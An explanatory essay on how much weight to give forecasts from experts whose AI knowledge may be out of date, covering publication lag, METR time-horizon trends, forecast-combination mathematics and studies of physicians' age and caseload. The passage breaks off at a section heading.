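# Weighting Forecasts from Experts Whose Knowledge May Be Out of Date

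## What can go out of date in an expert's judgment

Governments, companies and researchers often rely on expert forecasts and have to decide how much weight to give each one. In artificial intelligence (AI), these forecasts include dates by which machines will match human abilities and the odds that they will do great harm. One reason to give a forecast less weight is stale expertise, meaning knowledge or skill that was sound when the expert acquired it but no longer matches the field. Nobody appears to have compared the accuracy of AI forecasts with how long ago the forecasters last did hands-on AI work, so any estimate of how much less weight to give has to come from related evidence.

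Ruth, an invented expert, trained language models at a technology company until December 2023 and has managed research grants since. In December 2026, a government office asks her when AI will be able to complete, unaided, a software project that would take a skilled engineer a month. The office already has an answer she gave at a workshop in early 2024. Four things could be out of date: that earlier answer, her information about current systems, her skill at building them, and her understanding of what makes them improve.

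### The forecast and the information behind it

The age of a forecast is the easiest thing to check, because a timestamp shows it, and an old forecast can be updated by asking the expert again. But the publication date is often later than the date when the experts answered. For example, a large survey of AI researchers was conducted in 2023 and published in a journal in October 2025. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cited it in early 2026 as the most recent large survey, when its answers were at least two years old.

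80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, dates each group's forecast, which matters when comparing them. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, a panel of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions) gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2048. In 2023, another group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, using the same definition. The difference in dates can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts, because Samotsvety's members had also engaged much more deeply with AI.

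A new forecast can rely on old information. If Ruth answers tomorrow from what she remembers of 2023, her information will be three years old. Reading the literature would help her less than one might expect, because publications also lag behind the technology. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The median age of the newest model in each publication was 474 days. Among 2026 publications with an identifiable successor model, 97% appeared after the developer had released that successor.

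Slow journals explain only part of the lag. In articles whose history Gabashvili could trace, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the manuscript reached the journal, and publication took a median of 137 more days. In preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review, the newest model was a median of 218 days old. Switching from journals to preprints would save Ruth about nine months, but she would still be reading about models seven months old. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the average lag in medicine grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026, even though researchers kept moving to newer models.

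Days are a crude measure because some months bring more progress than others. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used an index of overall capability instead. Across 12,668 papers, the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best available at the time. The difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points. The 10.45 figure depends heavily on estimated test dates, though. In the 746 papers that gave the date, the gap was only 3.52 points, perhaps because careful authors also choose better models. The papers' wording may do more harm than the gap, since about half of the abstracts in the same audit drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models.

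Old evidence can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) contrasts a 500-day-old study, which may still be the authority on a past intervention, with a 20-day-old benchmark, which can mislead if its authors leave out how they ran the test. Similarly, Ruth's knowledge of how a training run fails may be as good as ever, even though the best coding-test score she remembers is out of date.

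Even people who use AI every day can have an out-of-date view of it, because the system they use may itself be outdated. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of two groups who talk past each other. One group has tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembers the silly mistakes, while the other uses the latest models for professional programming and research. When the programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked the voice mode in April 2026, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which indicated that it was a much older and weaker model.

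A short test can reveal this kind of staleness better than a CV, which gives at most a hint, or a timestamp, which gives none. The office could ask Ruth for the baseline value, meaning the current level of the quantity she is forecasting. If she gets it wrong, the office could tell her the correct value and let her forecast again. That seems a better first step than giving her forecast less weight.

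### Doing the work and talking about it

Ruth's CV shows when she stopped building models, but it is harder to know how quickly she lost the skill. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, found that people who stopped using a skill lost half of their initial gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13. These were procedural skills with a physical component, so it would be rash to infer from them how quickly research judgment declines. A practical test of whether Ruth can still train a model would not settle how well she forecasts.

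A forecaster may not need to be able to do a field's work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins was thinking of himself, having spent years from the mid-1990s among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project. Barish argued that noise measurements on a 40-metre prototype showed that the four-kilometre machines would be sensitive enough. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same optical configuration as the larger machines. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he thought this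 was an engineering matter.

Collins could not build a detector, but he held his own in that argument, which was more or less about a forecast. Collins and Evans maintain that someone who has learned a field only through talk can make technical judgments as well as a practitioner. Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a question-and-answer test that excluded mathematical questions. However, the judges compared answers, and nobody scored his predictions. He also accepted that the decision on the noise question was Barish's to make.

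Experts maintain contributory expertise through practice and interactional expertise through regular contact with practitioners. Collins and Evans suggest that without such contact, a person's command of a field's language would "atrophy, or become distorted", though they present this as an idea that still needs testing. Reading is a poor substitute. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. Specialists ignored it, but an outsider could not have learned that from the paper. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes what such an outsider lacks as tacit knowledge, the know-how that apprentices pick up inside a research community.

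Practitioners normally have both kinds, so Ruth had both when she left her company. How much of the second she has kept depends on whom she talks to. If she meets every week with people who train large models as part of her grants work, she may be more current than someone still building small ones in an isolated group. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, concede that the border between the two kinds is unclear for peer reviewers and committee members. They set managers aside as a more complicated case, which is unfortunate because many senior people who give AI forecasts are managers.

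Collins and Evans think outdated contributory expertise can disqualify a person. Their example is the scientists Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, whose views contributed to South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision not to distribute antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. The example is imperfect because both men were dissenters, and being out of date may have had little to do with their views.

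### The picture of what drives progress

Ruth could know every current score and still extrapolate badly if her idea of how the field advances is out of date. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Part of that difference comes from their ideas of how the field advances. Ruth formed hers in 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that researchers testing models early that year had no reasoning setting to turn off. Developers have since added reasoning modes, in which a model does extra computation before answering, and they routinely connect models to tools.

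Measurements of AI progress show how an expert's picture of the field can fall behind current information. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long human experts need for a task. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed half the time on tasks that take experts an hour. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of 4 minutes according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Sarma and colleagues give METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR figures for the horizon's doubling time of 196 days over 2019–2025, but 131 days since 2023.

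Ruth's month-long project is about 160 working hours. That is a little over 11 doublings from GPT-4 and five from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Starting point | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 4 minutes | March 2029 | March 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, about 5 hours | Summer 2028 | September 2027 |

These dates assume perfectly steady doubling and success only half the time, and developers have released stronger models since, so nobody should plan around them, but they do show which outdated figure matters more. Ruth's date moves by seven or eight months if she learns the newer score but keeps the slower pace, and by two years if she learns the faster pace but keeps the old score. She could hardly have known the faster pace when she left, because most of the period it is based on came afterwards.

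The slower pace may turn out to be the better guide. Recent trends can change, and newer forecasts do not always give earlier dates. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on Metaculus moved their 50% date for AGI two years later over the year to February 2026. An old model can also remain in use with new numbers. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which compares available computing power with estimates of the brain's, originally gave a date of around 2050 for AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who use it with updated trends now get about 2030.

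The office can't tell from a CV or a timestamp that Ruth's picture of the situation is out of date. It would have to ask for her reasoning, or ask her several short-range questions and check whether her errors are all in the same direction. Briefing her may not help, because she may fit the new facts into her old picture.

### Scoring and combining forecasts

To put a price on any of this, someone has to score forecasts. A probability forecast attaches a number to an event, such as an 80% chance. Forecasters have good calibration when their numbers match how often things happen: of all the events they put at 80%, about 80% occur. That is not enough by itself, because a person who always quotes the long-run average has good calibration and is not much use. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with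 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, and lower is better. If Ruth says 80%:

- the event happens, and she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- the event does not happen, and she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Scorers average this over many questions. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

Suppose Ruth gives a 20% chance that AI will manage the month-long project by the end of 2027, and a researcher who still builds models gives 60%. The simple average is 40%. If the office gives the active researcher three times Ruth's weight, the weighted average is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, ten points higher. Discounting Ruth would change nothing if the two agreed, and no choice of weights can correct the forecast if the whole panel shares the same outdated view of AI. How to set the weights is a separate mathematical problem.

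Ruth is a domain expert, whom the office chose for her knowledge of the subject regardless of her forecasting record. Superforecasters have a strong forecasting record but often lack subject knowledge. 80,000 Hours doubts that either group is reliable on AGI. Researchers can publish for years on one type of algorithm without learning to judge trends across the field. The superforecasters of 2022 lacked expertise in AI, and some of their predictions about the growth of computing power have proved wrong. Outdated knowledge affects the two groups differently, because a superforecaster with no AI background has no hands-on skill to lose and depends entirely on current information and a sound understanding of the field.

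### Why AI is a hard case

Knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly, and AI forecasts take longer to verify than weather forecasts, which can be checked the next morning. Sarma and colleagues count four major models released by four leading companies in the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December 2025. The International AI Safety Report needed two updates that autumn because capabilities were advancing too quickly for yearly publication.

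The questions people most want answered can take decades to resolve. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047. This means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. If Ruth gives a probability for 2047, she will get her Brier score two decades after most of her present knowledge has expired. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored, because nobody would be left to do it. Sarma and colleagues conclude that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI.

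Questions that resolve within a year or two can stand in for distant ones, though skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Short-term questions also require something to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

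## The mathematics of weighting an ageing source

Suppose the office asks both Ruth and the researcher who still builds models when AI will be able to do the month-long project. If the office knew how large each one's errors usually are, it could calculate how much weight to give each answer. The standard method is more than fifty years old and can be worked by hand. It shows that a stale expert is often worth keeping, but it relies on assumptions that fail in a field moving as fast as AI.

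### Weights from past errors

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. When the two forecasters' errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their error variances. For an unbiased forecaster, whose misses in each direction cancel out over many questions, the error variance is the average squared error.

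Say the active researcher's dates are typically off by two years and Ruth's by three, so that their variances are 4 and 9. Then:

- the researcher's weight is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/9) = 0.69;
- Ruth's weight is (1/9) ÷ (1/4 + 1/9) = 0.31;
- the variance of the combined forecast is 0.69² × 4 + 0.31² × 9 = 2.77.

A variance of 2.77 means a typical error of about one year and eight months, compared with two years for the researcher alone. Ruth is clearly the worse forecaster, but the office still gains by listening to her because her mistakes partly cancel the researcher's. Even a plain average of the two forecasts has a variance of 3.25, which is below the researcher's 4.

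The age of an expert's knowledge affects their weight through the variance of their error. If the state of the field wanders at random after the expert stops following it, that variance grows by the same amount every year. For Ruth's variance to rise from 4 to 9 in the three years since she left her company, it has to grow by about 1.67 a year, a figure invented for this example.

| Years since the expert was current | Error variance | Weight beside a fresh expert | Combined variance |
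|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.41 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.31 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.22 | 3.11 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.43 |

On these assumptions, the weight shrinks slowly and never reaches zero. An expert twelve years out of date still improves the combined forecast a little, so excluding experts more than, say, five years out of date would throw away information.

### When experts make the same mistakes

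This result depends heavily on the two experts' errors being independent. Ruth and the active researcher probably had similar training and read many of the same papers, so they will tend to be wrong together. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) describes forecasts as almost always positively correlated, often highly. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that the two errors always rise and fall in proportion.

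Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the variance of a combination of two forecasts with weights w and 1 − w, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ:

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The last term is the amount that shared mistakes add to the total. With standard deviations of 2 and 3, the total is smallest when the weight on Ruth is (4 − 6ρ) ÷ (13 − 12ρ).

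| Correlation | Ruth's best weight | Variance at that weight | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 3.49 | 4.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 3.81 | 5.65 |

Ruth's weight reaches zero at a correlation of two-thirds, which is the ratio of the active researcher's standard deviation to Ruth's. A staler expert's weight reaches zero at a lower correlation. For the expert who has been away twelve years, with a standard deviation of 4.9, that correlation is 0.41. Once the correlation between Ruth and the active researcher passes 0.25, the office would do better to ask only the active researcher than to take a plain average of their two forecasts.

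The negative weight in the bottom row makes sense if two people share most of their errors and one of them exaggerates those errors, because the gap between their answers then shows which way both are wrong. When the researcher says 2028 and Ruth says 2030, the formula gives a date about half a year before 2028. An office would need to be very confident in its estimate of the correlation to act on that date.

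Recruiting more experts of the same kind does not solve the problem. If every member of a panel has variance 9 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average of k members has a variance of 9 × (0.5 + 0.5/k). That is 6.75 for two members and 4.95 for ten, and it never falls below 4.5, which is still higher than a single fresh expert's variance of 4.

Real panels can behave much like this. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) modelled the US Survey of Professional Forecasters by assuming that all forecasters' errors are equally correlated. The model fitted the data nearly perfectly for both growth and inflation. The gains from adding respondents shrank quickly enough that the survey might need fewer than it uses. Economists forecasting inflation get regular feedback, which AI forecasters mostly lack, so the correlation among AI forecasters' errors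 could be quite different.

### The cost of estimating the weights

So far we have assumed that the office knows the variances, but in practice it has to estimate them. As a result, simple averages often beat weights that ought to be better, which statisticians call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of this research and find general agreement that simple schemes are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, for instance, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

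Claeskens and colleagues explain the puzzle by treating the weights as uncertain. In the simplest case, where the errors in the weights are unrelated to the forecasts, this uncertainty increases the variance of the combined forecast by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. For Ruth and the researcher with independent errors, the second factor is 4 + 9 = 13. The ideal weights give a variance only 0.48 lower than a plain average does, so the advantage disappears once the standard error of the estimated weight exceeds about 0.19. An office that can say only that the researcher deserves "somewhere between half and nine-tenths" of the weight might as well split it equally.

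If the errors are independent and normally distributed, estimated weights start to beat the plain average at about five scored forecasts from each expert. For questions about when AI will reach human level, experts usually have none. The forecasts would also have to come from a period when Ruth's knowledge was about as out of date as it is now, and it gets more out of date while the office waits for the answers. The office can get a track record sooner by using test questions with known answers, the basis of Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts.

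Correlations are harder still to estimate. Wang and colleagues report that, in large comparisons, weights calculated without correlations did better than weights that included them. The loss in accuracy from ignoring correlations can be modest. At a correlation of 0.5, weights of 0.69 for the researcher and 0.31 for Ruth give a combined variance of 4.05, compared with a best possible 3.86. The 4.05 is slightly worse than the office would get from the researcher alone.

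### Giving knowledge a half-life

Recency weighting, which gives newer forecasts more weight than older ones, needs no track record at all. Its usual form is exponential discounting:

weight = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of one year, knowledge that is a year old gets half the weight of fresh knowledge, and Ruth's three-year-old knowledge gets an eighth. If she is paired with one expert whose knowledge is fresh, she gets 11% of the total weight, compared with 31% in the first example.

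The formula is convenient, but it assumes a particular pattern of change in the expert's field. If weights are inversely proportional to error variances, an expert's variance must double with every half-life. A half-life of about 2.6 years matches the earlier example at three years, when Ruth has four-ninths of a fresh expert's weight. After twelve years, however, exponential discounting leaves her only 4% of a fresh expert's weight, while assuming random drift leaves her 17%.

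Exponential discounting also treats every year alike. The arrival of reasoning models probably made more old knowledge obsolete than several quieter years before it, and a smooth curve cannot represent such a jump. The method applies one rate to everything an expert knows, so Ruth's understanding of failed training runs loses value as quickly as her memory of test scores. The office still has to choose whether to use the age of the forecast, the information behind it, or Ruth's last hands-on work. Data from forecasting tournaments can help with the choice of half-life, at least for the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

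Organisers can also apply a half-life to an expert's past *errors*, so that recent misses count for more. This makes sense when experts' relative skill changes, such as when one of them stops practising. Wang and colleagues note that such schemes adapt well to change but make the estimated weights noisier, and that they work quite poorly when nothing is changing. If the office scores one question a year and gives errors a one-year half-life, its discounted record will never contain more information than three equally weighted questions would. With one question a month, the limit rises to about 35, which is why a short half-life is practical only for an expert who gets frequent feedback.

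### Following whoever is best at the moment

A different approach is to drop age altogether and let results move the weights. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied sequences of predictions in which different experts are best at different times. Their aim was to do nearly as well as someone who knew in advance when to switch from one expert to the next. The simplest of these methods is called fixed share, and Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, set it out as a loop:

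1. Combine the experts' predictions using the current weights.
2. Wait for the outcome.
3. Cut each expert's weight according to how badly that expert did, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Take a small fraction of everyone's weight and divide it equally among all the experts.

Ruth and the active researcher each start with a weight of 0.5. Ruth gives an event a 20% chance, the researcher gives it 60%, and it happens. One common way to penalise losses is to multiply each expert's weight by the probability they gave the actual outcome. This yields 0.10 for Ruth and 0.30 for the researcher, or 0.25 and 0.75 after rescaling to sum to 1. If the fraction in the last step is a tenth, Ruth's weight becomes 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.275.

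The benefit of the last step, sharing, appears over a run of questions. If the same thing happens ten times in a row, Ruth's weight falls to about 1/59,000 of the researcher's without sharing, but settles at about 7% of the total with it. Suppose the field then changes, so that Ruth assigns 60% probability to each actual outcome and the researcher assigns 20%. Ruth would need ten successes to draw level without sharing, but with it she has most of the weight after three. The drawback is that she keeps her 7% even if the field never changes in her favour.

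The fraction of weight to share is roughly the chance that the best expert will change between one question and the next. Koolen and van Erven (2010) call this the switching rate in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*. Nobody knows the rate beforehand, but Bousquet shows how to tune it automatically in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*. This adds about as much loss as learning how often a biased coin lands heads.

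Bousquet and Warmuth also tried returning the shared weight in proportion to experts' earlier weights instead of equally. This suits a panel in which the same few people take turns being best. If AI development went back to something like the methods of 2023, Ruth would regain her influence faster than someone who had never done well.

All of this depends on step 2. Fixed share has a guaranteed limit on how much more it can lose than the best sequence of experts chosen in hindsight, where loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For a plausible panel of 20 experts, with one change of best expert and the most favourable switching rate, the extra loss is at most 11.8 over 120 monthly questions, or 0.10 a question. Over ten yearly questions it is at most 9.1, or 0.91 a question. Answering 50% every time loses only 0.69 a question, so the guarantee is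 worthless with yearly outcomes. The method may do better than its guarantee, but an office that uses it to weight forecasts for 2047 will still have its starting weights in 2046, because there will have been no outcomes to update them.

Fixed share also uses each expert's predictions unchanged, and Koolen and van Erven show how old experience can make those predictions worse. They built artificial data in ten segments, with values rising by either 0.1 or 0.3 at each step, and created one learning expert for each pace. Experts that learned from all the data did far worse than experts that learned only from the segments that suited them, because observations from the other segments distorted what they learned. The example is contrived to show this effect, but an expert who learned about AI when it was advancing at a different pace is in much the same position.

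### An old level and an old growth rate

The inverse-variance formula assumes that errors in the two directions cancel out, but an out-of-date expert's errors don't when the field moves steadily one way. Someone who thinks this year's AI is the same as last year's will nearly always underestimate it, so their error includes bias as well as noise.

Measure ability in hours, as METR does with the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Suppose that ability doubles every 6 months, that it now stands at 4 hours, and that the question is when it will reach 32. The calculation is:

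time to target = doubling time × number of doublings still needed

Going from 4 hours to 32 takes three doublings, so at six months per doubling the right answer is 18 months. An expert who takes last year's figure of 1 hour as current will count five doublings and answer 30 months. The error of 12 months equals the age of the information and would be the same for any other target. If the expert also believes that each doubling takes 12 months, the answer becomes 60 months.

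| Level the expert takes as current | Believes ability doubles every 6 months | Believes ability doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (correct) | 18 months | 36 months |
| 1 hour (a year old) | 30 months | 60 months |

Using the old level alone makes the expert's forecast 12 months too late, and using the old growth rate alone makes it 18 months too late. Using both makes it 42 months too late, more than the sum of the two errors, because the expert counts two unnecessary doublings and allows too long for each.

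The error from an old growth rate also increases with the distance to the target. For a target of 256 hours, six doublings away, the old level still throws the forecast off by 12 months, but the old rate throws it off by 36. The old level causes the larger error only when the target is less than two doublings away, and most of what people want to know about advanced AI is further off than that.

An outdated level is also easier to correct than a wrong doubling time. If the expert has the right doubling time and remembers that the 1-hour figure is a year old, subtracting that year from the time needed for five doublings leaves 18 months, the correct forecast. With the wrong doubling time, the same subtraction only reduces the forecast from 60 months to 48.

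An outdated rate can make forecasts too early as well as too late. If progress slowed and ability doubled every 12 months instead of every 6, an expert who still assumed the old rate would expect the 32-hour level 18 months too early.

In January 2026, for example, Ajeya Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast started from a current figure of about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

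In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, the rise to that level was more than half the growth Cotra had forecast for the whole year. The measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the number literally. Still, the case fits the arithmetic. Cotra started from an up-to-date level, adjusted partway for a faster rate, and by March considered the forecast much too conservative.

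ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. An expert could have learned the 210-day figure correctly and kept it for only two years.

Recent rates are less certain because they come from fewer models, and the level is also hard to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in November 2026, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every 6 months, that factor equals about seven months of progress, so even a perfectly informed expert could start from a level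 more than half a year out. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might alter the doubling time as well.

Assuming a constant doubling time is a simplification. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* shows that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An expert who judged the pace of progress during the easy stretch might overestimate later progress. The 32-hour target is also hard to measure. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

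### Correcting a bias that everyone shares

Bias in only one expert changes the best weights, though less than one might expect. If Ruth's and the researcher's errors are independent, and Ruth also has a bias of one year from using the old level, her best weight falls only from 0.31 to 0.29, because one year is small beside her typical error of three. A bias of three and a half years, from using both the old level and the old rate, cuts it to 0.16. If the office left her weight at 0.31 despite this larger bias, it would on average combine the researcher's 18 months with Ruth's 60 and get 31, which is 13 months too late.

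If every member of the panel assumes the 1-hour figure is current, their answers will centre on 30 months, and so will any weighted average of them. Enlarging the panel reduces the noise and makes the answers appear to converge, so the office becomes more confident in a date that is still a year late.

One remedy is to add a correction to the combined forecast. Wang and colleagues describe regressions that include a constant term. If a panel's forecasts have consistently been 12 months late, the constant subtracts 12 months. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes basing the correction on the panel's latest errors, using the history of errors to estimate how much of a miss will recur. If about half of each miss tends to recur, a panel whose latest forecast was 12 months late has 6 months subtracted from its next one. Both methods need past outcomes, and a correction learned while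 ability doubled every 6 months will be wrong once the pace changes.

Fresh information, such as a corrected baseline value, helps even before outcomes are known. In the example, using the latest level reduces the 60 months to 36. The remaining error comes from the growth rate. The office cannot look that rate up, because it has to judge whether the recent pace or the longer trend will continue.

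## Lapsed practice among doctors, surgeons and financial analysts

The calculation for Ruth assumed that her error variance grows by about 1.67 a year, an invented figure. Medicine and finance are natural places to look for a real one because hospitals record who treated each patient and whether the patient lived, and financial databases record each analyst's forecasts and the company's actual earnings.

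Researchers have used these records to study four things that are easy to confuse: age, years of experience, current volume of hands-on work, and time away from practice. Stale expertise has most to do with current volume and time away, but most of the medical research uses age or years in practice, which are easier to look up. Suppose Ruth is 45, worked in AI for fifteen years before she moved to grants three years ago, and now does no hands-on work. In many of these studies, she would look identical to a colleague of the same age and experience who still trains models.

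### Years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32, performance fell with experience on every outcome. In another 13, it fell on some outcomes and showed no relation on the rest. Thirteen found no relation, two found that performance rose and then fell, and two found any lasting improvement.

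The results were most consistent for knowledge, with all twelve studies finding that older doctors, or those with longer careers, knew less. One study surveyed 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in the treatments that improve survival, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which research had discredited.

Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors acquire a "toolkit" in training and do not update it regularly. They add that doctors adopt a new technique more easily if it fits what they already know than if it requires a change of theory. Less aggressive surgery for early breast cancer required such a change. Ruth's old picture of how AI advances may be hard to replace for the same reason.

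Only seven of the studies looked at patients' health outcomes, and three of those found no relation. In the strongest study, which covered 39,007 heart-attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, or about 10% over twenty years. Choudhry and colleagues warn that researchers who found no effect of age may not have published that result.

Ajmi and Aase (2021), in *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, did the same count for studies published between 2004 and 2020 and got a very different result. Of 63 evaluations, 27 found at least partly better care from more experienced doctors, 22 found no association and 14 found at least partly worse care. Ajmi and Aase concluded that there was no clear overall association.

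Safety was the exception. Six of the eleven safety studies favoured experienced doctors, mostly in surgery, and none favoured inexperienced ones. In the most comprehensive of the eleven, complications in childbirth fell each year by 0.21% in a doctor's first decade, 0.11% in the second and 0.05% in the third.

The two reviews reach different conclusions partly because they covered different outcomes. Choudhry and colleagues reviewed mostly studies of doctors' knowledge and whether they followed guidelines, while Ajmi and Aase reviewed mostly studies of patients' health. The gap is narrower for health outcomes alone. The older doctors in the first review had also trained before evidence-based medicine became normal, and most of them had probably retired by the time of the second. Ajmi and Aase also counted a large caseload as experience, so some of their positive results reflect current caseloads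 rather than long careers.

Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, looked only at age and still found mixed results across 17 studies of 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, although the differences in deaths from the operation itself were inconsistent and often insignificant. In the only three studies of medical care, younger doctors seemed to do better. Heybati and colleagues rated every study as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

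A meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, points the other way for surgeons. Patient mortality was 14% higher with old surgeons than with middle-aged ones, but did not differ clearly between old and young surgeons. Differing definitions of "older" may explain some of the conflict, since the category started anywhere from 45 to 65 in the surgical studies that Heybati and colleagues reviewed.

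### Doctors who still see many patients

A study of doctors' age and patient outcomes is hard to interpret if older doctors get sicker patients. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, reduced this problem by studying hospitalists, who specialise in treating hospital inpatients. Hospitalists usually work scheduled shifts, so which one a patient gets depends largely on arrival time. In the study, patients of older and younger hospitalists had similar illnesses.

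The study covered 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over between 2011 and 2014, under 18,854 doctors. Tsugawa and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and compared doctors within the same hospital. The shares of patients who died within 30 days were:

- 10.8% for doctors under 40;
- 11.1% for doctors aged 40 to 49;
- 11.3% for doctors aged 50 to 59;
- 12.1% for doctors aged 60 and over.

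If the doctor's age is the cause, one more patient dies for every 77 treated by a doctor over 60 instead of one under 40. Using years since the end of training instead of age gave similar results. However, the pattern depended heavily on how many patients the doctor saw.

| Doctor's admissions per year | Change in odds of death for each extra ten years of age |
|---|---|
| Under 90 | +19% |
| 91 to 200 | +6% |
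| Over 201 | +1% (95% interval −1% to +3%) |

Age made no detectable difference among the busiest doctors. This may be because regular practice keeps skill and knowledge current. If so, a researcher who is still training models at 60 would benefit from that practice, but Ruth, who has stopped at 45, would not.

Tsugawa and colleagues point out that the cause could also run the other way, because doctors whose skills are declining may choose to see fewer patients or be pressured to. The oldest doctors may also have trained differently. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many older hospitalists probably began in primary care. They may never have been taught some of the knowledge they seem to have lost.

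Other studies have separated a doctor's present or past caseload from age, with conflicting results. Ajmi and Aase describe a study of 356 heart specialists and 145,247 procedures, in which deaths were lower for specialists with larger caseloads but unrelated to years since medical school. Rizzo, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Do older surgeons have safer hands?*, examined 954 lung transplants at one British centre. The odds of surviving 30 days rose by about 6% for each year of the surgeon's age, while the number of transplants the surgeon had already done made little difference to survival at 30 days and no detectable difference at five years. The transplant study is weak evidence that age itself helps, because it involved only 16 surgeons over thirty years and the older ones did more double-lung transplants, which may have better survival anyway.

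### Who is still practising

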